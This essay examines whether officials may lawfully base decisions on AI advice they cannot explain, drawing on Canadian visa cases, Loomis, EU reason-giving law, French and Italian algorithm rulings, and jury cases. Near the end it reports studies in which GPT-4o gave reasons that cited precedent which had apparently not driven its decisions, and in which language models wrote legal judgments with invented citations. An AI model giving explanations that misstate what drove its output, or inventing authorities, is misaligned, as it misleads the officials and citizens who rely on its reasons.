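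Afzal Raja, who had owned a restaurant in Iran for three decades, wanted to open another in a small Ontario town. The officer refused his application, doubting his sales estimates and noting that he had not secured premises. In *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Raja argued that Chinook let officers process many applications at once and write notes in "a fraction of the time", so nobody had properly assessed his. Justice Ahmed said Raja was free to show that Chinook had made the process unfair in his case, but had offered no evidence of it. The officer had overlooked that the company's papers listed Raja as a director, which might suggest haste, but the judge considered the error minor because the officer had other grounds for the refusal.

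The next two applicants won. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take a business degree in Canada. The officer objected that Safarian had previously studied a different subject, had held the same job for seven years, and had a letter from his employer that promised a promotion without mentioning a pay rise. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond noted that much of the officer's text was boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook, and he did not object to that in itself. But he found the specific reasons "devoid of logic", because people often take a business degree after training and working in another field.

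At the hearing, the government's lawyer defended the refusal by pointing out that the duties in the employer's letter matched Safarian's current job almost word for word, so the degree might not change his work at all. This was a better argument than any the officer had given, but the judge would not consider it because it was not in the officer's notes. On this approach, an official's own reasons are enough only if the official recorded them when making the decision.

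Five days later, the same judge decided *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management to build a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer answered her study plan with three stock sentences, one of which called the course redundant. Justice Grammond thought the officer had probably picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes. One sentence of explanation might have been enough, but the officer did not write one. The judge did not know whether Chinook had caused the problem, but he added that if such a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

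### *Mehrara* and the deleted records

Fatemah Mehrara, who trained as a chemical engineer, had run a production business in Iran that closed during the pandemic. She wanted a management degree to help her start another. The officer who refused her application doubted that the degree was a logical step and thought that bringing her son to Canada would weaken her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained either conclusion despite detailed evidence.

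All three successful applicants thus won on defects that judges also find in decisions made without software. The judges did not need to know how Chinook worked to compare the reasons with the application and see that they did not fit. This supports the view that ordinary review can deal with bad reasons whatever their source. But such review works only when the defect is visible in the text. An officer who had chosen her stock sentences more carefully might have refused the same people after an equally superficial look at their files.

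Mehrara also asked for the material that Chinook had generated in her case, including the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet. The department deletes this material every day. She argued that the court could not review the decision properly without it, and asked the court to stop presuming that officers in Chinook cases have considered all the evidence.

Justice Battista rejected both requests. He held that an applicant did not need the whole file to rebut the presumption, because reasons that fail to deal with important evidence already show that the officer overlooked it. A user manual compared the working notes to a "post-it note", and the officer's final reasons replaced them. The notes were evidence of what an officer was thinking, and "thoughts are only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a court assesses reasons. He also feared that judicial review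 would become unworkable if judges had to read every passing thought. His reasoning resembles the distinction between discovery and justification, although he did not use those terms.

The risk indicators were closer to AI advice. According to the applicants' evidence, a separate tool scans incoming applications for patterns that algorithms found in past cases of misrepresentation and similar problems. Staff may then investigate and pass the results to the visa officer. The judge accepted that badly chosen indicators could raise concerns about bias. But Mehrara's file recorded no indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

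He ended by warning that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators, the record might be incomplete without the deleted material. He added that the legal demand for justified decisions would be "hollow without a basic understanding" of how officials exercise their power. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the view, under which only the stated reasons matter and the department could delete everything else without harming anyone.

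In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on Administrative Law Matters, Paul Daly reads *Mehrara* as entitling an applicant to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision. On this reading, the government need not disclose more unless the reasons themselves suggest that officials used a tool in a way that could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. Daly compares this with the rule that protects officials' internal deliberations from scrutiny unless there is some sign of illegality. He concludes that people who want to learn about government technology should rely on access-to-information requests and press for new legislation.

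Later rulings followed the same line. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), as Mondaq describes it, a woman argued that officers must have relied on Chinook because her whole family had received similar refusals. The court answered that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court required "clear evidence" that Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable. *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) reports that in *Kamyab* (2026) the court upheld the refusal of another entrepreneur's work permit and rejected claims of mass refusal and inadequate reasons.

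Applicants cannot easily meet the demand for clear evidence when the department deletes that evidence. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that broad challenges to automation have generally failed, while challenges to specific faults in the reasons have done better, and that applicants often cannot get the information they need to show what a tool did. The court's approach is fair to applicants whose refusal letters contain visible mistakes, but it offers little to those whose letters read well even though the officer followed a faulty risk indicator.

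### A secret score alongside other grounds

A US state court had already dealt with a real prediction about a person in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision when he ruled out probation.

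The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that using the tool's scores to sentence him violated his right to due process, because he could not check their accuracy and because they described a group and not him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". Reports that contain the scores must include warnings for judges about the tool's secrecy, its reliance on group data and the questions studies have raised about its treatment of minority offenders.

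Chief Justice Roggensack concurred in *Loomis* to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to apply in practice. If the other factors justify the sentence by themselves, the score is unnecessary, and if they do not, the score has presumably made the difference. The majority thought a score could still help a judge weigh the other evidence. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but he said so only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody could test the claim.

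*Loomis* is also only a partial parallel for a benefits agency. It concerned a criminal sentence, and the tool was opaque because the company, which knew how it worked, kept that secret. Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with the scores. Still, the court accepted a score he could not examine only because the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and on this view an official must also have grounds other than the AI's advice.

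### Whether a decision needs a mental process

An official's reasons can justify a decision only if she actually made one. An Australian court considered what that requires in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). According to Accountants Daily, Mr Pintarich owed about $822,000 in tax and roughly $344,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official used a computer template to send him a letter accepting a lump sum of about $839,000, which the letter described as including the interest. The template did not let the official change the wording or the interest calculation. The tax office later said it had never agreed to cancel the interest.

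The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority held that a decision requires an official to go through a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and some outward sign of that conclusion. The letter looked like a decision, but it was not one in law because nobody had considered whether to cancel the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, and Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

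The majority's test fits the view that a person has to decide, but in this case it let a public body disown its own letter. A person who receives an official letter cannot know whether anyone was thinking when the computer produced it. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) found the debate about what counts as a decision intellectually engaging but practically no help in running a modern tax system. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision" in Australian law.

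The official in Ms K.'s case would probably pass the majority's test, because she went through a mental process, however brief, when she saw the flag and chose to suspend the payments. But passing the test would show only that she made a decision, and she would still need an adequate reason for it.

### The view applied to Ms K.

One way to apply the view is to remove every trace of the AI system from Ms K.'s file and see whether the remaining grounds support the suspension.

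The official's own reasons are enough in the version with the undeclared bank account. Once she has checked the account and the rule, her letter is as good as if a clerk had found the account by accident. She must still deal with what Ms K. says in reply, as the Canadian officers should have dealt with the study plans. If Ms K. explains that the money is her mother's, a stock sentence about undeclared accounts will not be an adequate answer.

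In the version with the score, the official has no reasons of their own left. The official could write that the model is usually right, but that is the argument from reliability, which depends entirely on the system.

The official might instead search the file for something that sounds like a reason. Suppose Ms K. twice reported a change in her earnings late, and the letter gives this as the ground for suspending her payments. If the agency suspends payments to everyone who reports late twice, the ground is adequate and the score was unnecessary. But suppose the agency normally sends such people a warning, and a neighbour with the same two late reports and a score of 0.40 keeps his payments. The score then explains why the agency treated the two differently, but the letter does not mention it, so a judge who read only the letter might find nothing wrong.

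This substitution is less safe than it looks in the visa cases. A Canadian visa applicant has to satisfy the officer that she will leave when her permit ends, so the officer can refuse by pointing to a gap in her evidence, and most applications have gaps. Ms K., by contrast, already receives her benefit, and a gap in her file does not show that she has broken a rule.

Ms K.'s official can treat the score as a reason to look further, as the Florida officer treated his dog's alert, but on this view she has to keep paying if she finds nothing. The agency's figure of 85 wrongful claims in every 100 flagged comes from investigators who established the facts in those cases. Its officials should therefore usually be able to find a ground when the score is right, but they would have to investigate each claim.

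## The case that unexplained advice makes a decision unlawful

Some legal scholars think that a letter based on Ms K.'s score would give her no reasons, however accurate the model is. On this view, the suspension would be unlawful wherever the law requires reasons. The view has its clearest legal basis in the European Union, whose treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly state a duty to give reasons.

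Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden University, has done much to develop this view. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), she and Michèle Finck ask whether EU bodies can meaningfully fulfil the duty to give reasons when AI systems inform their decisions. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear. They don't go as far as the strictest version of the view, but the argument for that version follows quite closely from Fink's account of the law.

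### What EU law requires reasons to contain

Under EU case law, a statement of reasons must be clear enough for a court to carry out its review, as in *Sytraval*. It must also give the people concerned enough information to know whether the decision may contain an error, and to challenge it. Fink (2021), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, takes this test from the Court of Justice's ruling in *Elf Aquitaine*.

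The duty is also connected to the right to be heard. According to *Article 41* (Fink and Gentile, 2023), an EU body must let people give their views before it takes a measure against them, and its reasons must show that it considered those views. A prediction without an explanation makes this difficult. Suppose Ms K. tells the official that she reported a change in her earnings late because she was in hospital. The official does not know whether the late report raised the score, so she cannot say whether Ms K.'s explanation should change anything.

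The Court of Justice accepts that an EU body's statement of reasons need not cover every relevant fact and point of law, and that the necessary detail depends on the circumstances. The statement may therefore be brief, but the reader must still be able to work out what to dispute.

### When the AI system only advises

Article 41 of the Charter makes no exception for decisions that an official took with help. Fink and Gentile give the example of a border officer who refuses a traveller entry because an AI system classified the traveller as a "security risk", but who cannot find out which factors led to the classification. The officer can only explain the refusal by saying "because the AI system said so", which Fink and Gentile think does not satisfy Article 41.

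If the officer would have admitted the traveller without the classification, the classification is the ground for the refusal. To find an error in it, the traveller would need to know what it was based on, perhaps an old conviction, an unusual route or a name he shares with someone else. Nobody can tell him, so he cannot use the officer's reasons in the way *Elf Aquitaine* requires. An EU court can annul a decision for lack of reasons without deciding whether the outcome was right, so it could annul the refusal even if the traveller is dangerous.

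A defender of the argument from reliability could answer that people can learn from an accuracy figure that a decision may contain an error. But any decision may contain an error, and *Elf Aquitaine* also requires enough information to challenge the decision, which the figure does not give Ms K.

Fink also raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence should lead one to reject it. An official may be able to write a justification while in effect just following the machine's advice. Fink suggests that the law could require authorities to explain how they took account of other information and other possible outcomes. Ms K.'s letter would then have to say what in her file counted in her favour and why the flag outweighed it, which an official who knew only the score could hardly do honestly.

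On this account, officials can fulfil the duty if they know which factors produced the AI system's output, or if they have verified a ground for the decision themselves, as with the undeclared bank account. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes circumstances in which a public body can fulfil the duty with reasons written by a language model.

The law is less clear about systems that fall in between, such as one that lists the main factors but not how it combined them. Fink writes that legislators should decide how detailed the reasons must be and how systems must be designed to provide them, because the people affected should not have to settle these questions in court. She was writing about the first draft of the EU's AI Act, and the final Act added a right to explanation for some high-risk systems.

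In *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), legal scholars from several countries consider a hypothetical case of this kind. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest" without further explanation. In the view of Leonardo Parona, who analyses the case under EU law, the refusal clearly lacks adequate reasons. He thinks that a reference to an unintelligible opinion would fail even the lenient standard that EU judges apply to brief statements, and that the Court of Justice would probably not accept reasons the authority supplied later.

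Matthias Zußner reaches the same result under Austrian law. He considers the refusal unlawful because Ms Tramp cannot tell which factors led to it, though adequate reasons do not require access to the program's source code. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares the national answers and finds that in most countries lawyers judge a decision by the same legal standards whether officials made it by hand, with fixed rules or with AI. This suggests that a decision becomes unlawful when officials base it on inscrutable advice and can give no other reasons, not merely because the advice is in the file.

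These are scholars' predictions about an imaginary case in which the authority gave an unusually poor explanation. It did not even offer system-level reasons, such as the program's record of accuracy. Actual court rulings are therefore better evidence of when judges will find a decision unlawful because it relied on unexplained advice.

### The ruling on airline passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with criteria the unit has set in advance, to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The software only advises, because staff must examine every match themselves before they pass it to the police or another authority.

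*A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* (2024) recounts that Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, decided in July 2017 to ask Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that applied the directive. The court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose 2022 ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

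The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court of Justice held that this word excludes self-learning AI systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned, more broadly, that the opacity of such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Individual review by staff could become redundant, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, particularly if they wanted to show that a match was discriminatory.

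This is the strongest judicial support for the view, because a human reviewed the software's output before any decision was made. The judges saw that an analyst who does not know why the program flagged a passenger has little to review. They also required that the passenger be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that he can decide whether to go to court. The authorities may withhold the actual criteria during the administrative procedure. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

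The ruling even casts doubt on using an AI score only as a reason to investigate. The arguments from reliability and from the official's own reasons would both allow Ms K.'s agency to use her score this way. But a match under the directive also leads only to further examination, and the Court of Justice still ruled out using self-learning systems to produce it.

But the holding depends on one word in one directive, and national benefit laws rarely use that word. The court also had particular reason for caution because the system screens large numbers of travellers whom nobody suspects and produces what the judges called a "fairly substantial number" of false matches. The court's remarks on opacity are qualified with "might" and "may", and they concern the right to a remedy, which supports the duty to give reasons but is separate from it. Its later ruling on credit scores, *Dun & Bradstreet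 Austria*, rests on data protection law instead.

It is also uncertain whether the ruling excludes a model like the one in Ms K.'s case. Her agency's model learned from past investigations and then stopped changing, so its criteria are fixed in advance in the sense that it does not revise them while in use. But nobody can say what those criteria are. The court required the units to set targeted and specific criteria, to take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as against him, and to review the criteria regularly. Staff could not do this with criteria they were unable to state. The judges' reasoning about opacity therefore seems to cover her agency's model, although the wording of their holding does not.

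### Self-revising algorithms in France

The French Constitutional Council examines laws before they take effect. In 2018 a group of senators asked it to review a data protection law that extended the government's power to make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. The senators argued that officials who used a self-learning algorithm would not know the rules on which they had based a decision. The Council upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), but only because of the conditions attached to that power.

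An authority that decides solely by algorithm must say so in the decision and, if asked, explain the algorithm's main features. If disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a legally protected secret, the authority may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. The person affected must be able to appeal within the administration, and the officials hearing the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. The law also bars using sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in these decisions.

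The Council then required the authority to have enough command of the system, and of any changes to it, to explain to each person in detail and intelligibly how the system processed her case. It concluded from this that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. An authority could perhaps meet this condition by approving each new version of its model, but it would still have to explain the individual result, which it cannot do if the model is inscrutable. The requirement to explain therefore excludes more systems than the rule about self-revision does.

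However, this applies only to decisions based solely on an algorithm. The official in Ms K.'s case made the decision herself, at least formally, and the ruling does not forbid officials to consider the output of a self-revising system. A public body could try to escape the restriction by having someone approve every result.

The Council considered algorithms that assist human decision makers in *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC* (2020), after a students' union challenged the secrecy of the tools that universities use to sort applications. It accepted limits on access to the tools, partly because admissions panels had to assess the candidates themselves. But after admissions were over, each university had to publish the criteria it had applied and how far it had used algorithms. French law thus demands less where a person decides, but it still requires some disclosure of the algorithm's role.

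### The Italian teachers

Italy's rulings arose from a large recruitment of schoolteachers in 2015, in which the education ministry used an algorithm to match teachers with posts across the country. The algorithm assigned a group of upper secondary teachers to lower secondary schools in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the recruitment, teachers who ranked below them got posts in their chosen subjects and home provinces. Nobody could explain to the first group why this had happened.

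The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, found for the teachers in *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019). The court wrote that public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate large, standardised procedures that involve no discretion, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative act, subject to the same principles as any other. The algorithm therefore had to be "conoscibile" (knowable), including who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reached its results, what priorities it applied and which data it treated as relevant. The ministry also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges could read it.

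The court held that it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and that this defect alone invalidated the procedure. The court also had other evidence of a fault, because the law required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferences in order and the results did not appear to follow them.

In December 2019 the same court went further in *Sentenza n. 8472* (2019), a case about teachers whom an algorithm had transferred far from home although nearer posts were free. This time the judges had no proof of specific legal breaches, and they found the method unlawful simply because it was not transparent. They allowed public bodies to use algorithms in discretionary decisions as well, but set two minimum guarantees for all algorithmic public decisions. People must be able to know the system and its criteria in full, and the responsible authority must be able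 to check that the results are logical and lawful. Supplier confidentiality is no defence, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires.

These guarantees are wide enough to cover advice. The court described an algorithm as a tool of procedure and investigation within an ordinary administrative process, and required a human contribution that could check, confirm or reject the automated result. It cited *Loomis* as an example of the principle that an algorithm should not decide alone. An official can reject an inscrutable score but cannot check its logic.

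The Italian rulings are hard to apply to inscrutable AI because they concerned a different kind of opacity. The ministry argued that its algorithm was only a mathematical version of its instructions. If so, somebody could have explained it, and the ministry had failed to do so. The court did not have to deal with a system that was too complex to explain. It mentioned "deep learning" in April only to say that the administration must keep testing and updating such systems. In December it asked the ministry to clarify the instructions and the workings of the program "if and in so far as" anyone could reconstruct them, which might leave room for a system whose workings nobody can reconstruct.

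Other Italian judges have been stricter. In *Sentenza n. 6606* (2019), another case about teachers' transfers, the regional administrative court for Lazio held that a failure to give reasons impairs the constitutional right to bring and defend a case in court whenever it prevents first the person and then the judge from following the authority's logic. On that approach, intrinsic complexity would be no excuse, because the judge still cannot follow the logic, even if nobody is hiding it.

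Article 14 of Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, deals directly with AI advice. Public bodies may use AI only to support official decisions, must let the people affected know how it works, and must leave the decision and the responsibility for it to a person. The article does not specify how much anyone must know about a model that its own developers cannot explain, so Italian judges will probably have to decide.

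None of these courts annulled an official's own decision on the ground that the AI system advising her was too complex to explain. The Court of Justice came closest when it ruled on what kind of software the directive permits. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that public bodies can make AI systems fit the requirements of good administration. The rulings are compatible with that view, since each allowed automation on conditions. But the conditions were much the same in all three legal systems, and they required someone to be able to explain how the automated system had reached its result. A public body with an inscrutable model cannot meet that requirement for an individual case.

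### Experts whom officials do not understand

The most obvious objection is that the view would forbid too much. A pensions official who refuses a disability claim on a radiologist's advice cannot read the scan, and a planning committee may be unable to follow an engineer's calculations. If officials could not lawfully act on advice they do not understand, much of government would have to stop.

Fink notes that under EU law, an authority may escape liability for damages if it reasonably relied on another authority's assessment. In the cases she cites, that other authority was the European Commission, but she thinks the idea may extend to AI systems. Even if it does, the rule could only spare Ms K.'s agency from paying compensation for an unlawful decision, and a court could still annul the suspension.

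Scholars who hold this view can reply that the law requires only that the grounds for a decision exist somewhere people can find them, and has never required the official to understand everything. The radiologist's report describes what she saw and where, the claimant's lawyer can question her, and a second radiologist can look at the same scan. The official may adopt the first radiologist's reasons, as *Dover* allows in English law. By contrast, a second model that also gave Ms K. a high score would add another number but no reasons.

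EU judges have applied this standard to human advisers. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission had refused to let a university import an electron microscope duty-free, relying on a group of experts whose opinions it always followed. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because nothing showed that the group had the technical knowledge it needed, the university had no chance to put its case to the group, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate.

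*R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020) is closer to Ms K.'s situation. Dutch officials had refused two people visas because other member states had objected to them. The Court of Justice held that each refusal must identify the objecting state and its specific ground, with the essence of its reasons where appropriate. The applicants could use even this limited information, because they could challenge the objection in the state that had made it, where somebody knew the reasons. A defender of AI advice might say that a score with a short description of the model is hardly less informative, but nobody knows the reasons for Ms K.'s score.

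Anyone who gives this answer must also apply it to human experts. Experienced doctors and inspectors sometimes trust an impression they cannot put into words, and an official could not refuse a claim on such an impression alone. A medical adviser who wrote only "not disabled" would have given the pensions official a bare prediction too. That consequence seems acceptable, since a court would probably send the official back for a proper report. The harder case is the adviser who makes up her mind on the impression and then writes a full and convincing report.

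## The case for judging AI by the standard set for human officials

Some scholars think the law should require no more of officials when an AI system helps them decide than when it doesn't. Officials have never had to disclose the true causes of their decisions, only to give an adequate legal justification. For example, if a medical adviser trusts an impression and then writes a convincing report, a court would usually accept the report even though it doesn't reveal what led her to her conclusion.

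*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes legal explanations from causal ones. A causal explanation describes the process in a brain or computer that produced a decision. A legal explanation connects the facts of the case to the rule that governs it.

Olsen and colleagues give the example of a Danish law under which municipalities compensate parents who lose earnings while caring at home for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". Suppose a municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious. To appeal, the parent needs to know what counts as serious and why this illness does not, perhaps because it is missing from an official list of diagnoses. A record of the caseworker's brain activity would not help her, and Olsen and colleagues think a record of a model's calculations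 would not either. They favour research into transparent algorithms but oppose any rule that demands more transparency when officials use AI than when they do not.

The standard for human officials still requires a minimum of explanation. Olsen and colleagues cite *Hentrich v. France* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights found an authority's reasons "too summary and general" for Mrs Hentrich to challenge. A letter that gave only Ms K.'s score would fall below that minimum, so the argument does little to support systems that only output a prediction. It matters most for systems that write reasons, such as language models.

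### The charge of a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors made a similar argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They suspect that critics overestimate how well people can explain themselves and so expect too much of AI. A good explanation of why someone acted mentions her beliefs and aims, not her neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors think that explanations of AI decisions should work at the same level.

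*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) found no general justification for a right to have a human decide one's case. The article concerns decisions that machines make alone, but its points about reasons also apply to advice. Huq argues that other people's minds are black boxes too. We guess what others believe, usually well enough, and question them afterwards. Officials also often act without giving reasons, such as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court refuses to hear an appeal.

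Most of these examples come from areas where the law does not require written reasons, so they do not show that an official who owes Ms K. reasons may leave them out.

Huq's argument about errors is stronger. A human reviewer corrects some of a machine's mistakes but also adds new ones, so the total may rise. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. He suggests people may be better off with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least sound training data and performance that meets the industry's usual standards.

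In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that arguments from human failings leave out the emotional and moral side of decisions about people. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machines should not currently make decisions with an ethical component. That exception may be large. Whether a child's illness is serious enough to deserve public money is partly an ethical question, so Huq's argument might not cover the Danish example.

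### Juries that give no reasons

Juries pose the hardest problem for the view that anyone who exercises power over individuals must always give reasons. In most European countries with traditional juries, the jurors deliberate in secret and do not explain their verdict. Belgian jurors used to be told that the law required them to answer only one question: "Are you inwardly convinced?" If a state can imprison someone on an unexplained verdict, it is fair to ask why it should not be allowed to stop someone's benefits on unexplained AI advice.

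The European Court of Human Rights examined the Belgian jury system in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). Taxquet stood trial with seven others over the murder of a politician. After more than two months of evidence, the jury answered 32 questions with yes or no. Only four concerned him, and they used the same general wording as the questions about the other defendants.

The court held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. The court therefore looks for other safeguards against arbitrary decisions, which may include the judge's guidance to the jury, precise questions and a right of appeal. In an earlier case against a defendant named Papon, the jury answered 768 questions, and the court considered these precise enough to make up for the missing reasons. The court ruled unanimously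 for Taxquet because the four questions about him were not precise enough to show which evidence had persuaded the jurors or what part they thought he had played, and he had no ordinary appeal.

The court applied the same test in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016) and found the safeguards adequate. Seven dissenting judges thought the jury should have given reasons for finding the defendant criminally responsible.

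*Taxquet* partly supports the parity argument, because the court accepted that a person can understand a decision from the whole procedure, not only from a statement of reasons. A benefits agency could try something similar by dividing a decision into precise questions, such as whether Ms K. had undeclared income in March. But she would learn even less from a single score of 0.81 than Taxquet did from the four answers in his case.

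The court also treated juries as a special case. It respected the wish of some states to involve citizens in criminal justice, but repeated that professional judges must state their grounds clearly. The Belgian government had argued that jurors have their own legitimacy because they represent the people. A benefits official who consults a model cannot claim that legitimacy. Even for juries, the exception may be narrowing. An article abstract on ECHR Blog (2011) suggests that parts of the judgment could threaten unreasoned verdicts, and Belgium had already changed its law in 2009 to require the main reasons for a verdict.

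Under the Belgian reform, professional judges help to write the reasons after the jury has reached its verdict. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the result in *Taxquet*, doubted that such reasons reflect the jurors' opinion, because the judges took no part in the deliberations. The same doubt arises when a language model writes the reasons for an official's decision, or an official writes the reasons for a model's decision.

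### The administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues propose adapting Alan Turing's 1950 test to check that AI-drafted decisions meet the human standard. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

In their version, the authority sends a share of its cases, say 10 per cent, to both a caseworker and an AI system. Each drafts a full decision with reasons, in a standard format that makes it harder to recognise the author by style. A second official receives both drafts without knowing which one the AI system wrote. She chooses the draft that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better to the citizen, then finalises and signs it. The authority adds the signed decision to the AI system's training data.

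Olsen and colleagues describe passing their test in two ways. They first say that the authority should allow algorithmic decisions only when a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones. In the test procedure, however, the official picks the better draft rather than guessing who wrote it. The two standards can give different results. An AI draft might be recognisable because it is unusually thorough, or indistinguishable from a human draft because both are poor.

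A draft that loses the comparison does not go to the citizen, and the system learns from the signed decision instead. But the proposal sets no pass mark and does not specify how many losses should lead an authority to withdraw the system.

The paper also describes a simpler arrangement, which an authority could combine with the test. The AI system drafts perhaps 80 per cent of the decisions, caseworkers draft the rest, and an official finalises them all. The human drafts keep the system from learning only from its own earlier work. Without them, it might keep refusing compensation for an illness that doctors now regard as serious.

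If Ms K.'s agency used the test, a caseworker and a language model would each draft a letter about her two late reports. The caseworker might propose a warning, the agency's usual response, while the model proposed suspension. The reviewer would see the disagreement and could look into it. Nevada's unemployment referees will have no second draft to compare. According to Pasquale, the state will also investigate whenever a referee disagrees with the AI system, which could discourage referees from disagreeing.

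Slosser has since acknowledged several limits. The test suits only routine written decisions with many earlier cases. People may distrust a letter from a machine even if a human would have written the same words. And if today's reasons are too thin, using them as the standard may make them harder to improve.

### Experiments with people and language models

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The original researchers had varied whether a precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The sympathetic defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, while the unsympathetic one mocked the tribunal. Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination, and asked for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

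The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, although sympathy had no legal relevance. None of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. It cited precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and the statute in 76 per cent, while the judges cited precedent in 61 per cent of theirs and the statute in 34 per cent. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

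The comparison is imperfect because the judges had only an hour and GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the longest documents. But it is good evidence that people's stated reasons can omit what influenced them.

GPT-4o's reasons had the same weakness. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, the precedent stopped having a clear effect on its decisions, yet it still cited precedent in 89 per cent of its explanations. A reviewer reading one of these explanations would not have known that the precedent had probably made no difference.

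*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), a study of disability assessments, is closer to Ms K.'s case. Human experts and language models decided whether to grant a disability benefit and rated how well the person functioned. Neither group's ratings had a statistically significant relationship to its decisions. A model could therefore match the experts and be just as inconsistent, which is a reason to base the standard on what the law requires rather than on what officials typically do.

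Language models can also write persuasive text that fails on close reading. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the entrance exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but the official examiners gave the models' written judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100. Some judgments looked authentic but contained wrong or invented citations. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher. Still, the examiners found the errors because they checked the texts against the law, and a busy official who only compares two drafts might miss them.

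An authority could run a safer test on cases that a tribunal has already decided, so that the reviewer can check the drafts against the tribunal's assessment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators similarly rated models' reasoning on 22 European human rights cases against the court's assessment.

### Differences between an official and a model

A parent who receives a refusal can ask the caseworker what she meant by "serious", and a superior can discipline the caseworker if she made the reasons up. Olsen and colleagues can answer that the authority remains responsible for every decision, and Slosser adds that people can question it in ordinary language. But an official who signed an AI draft can explain only why she found it convincing. If that explanation is enough, the defence depends on the official's own reasons, and comparing human and machine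 drafters adds little to it.

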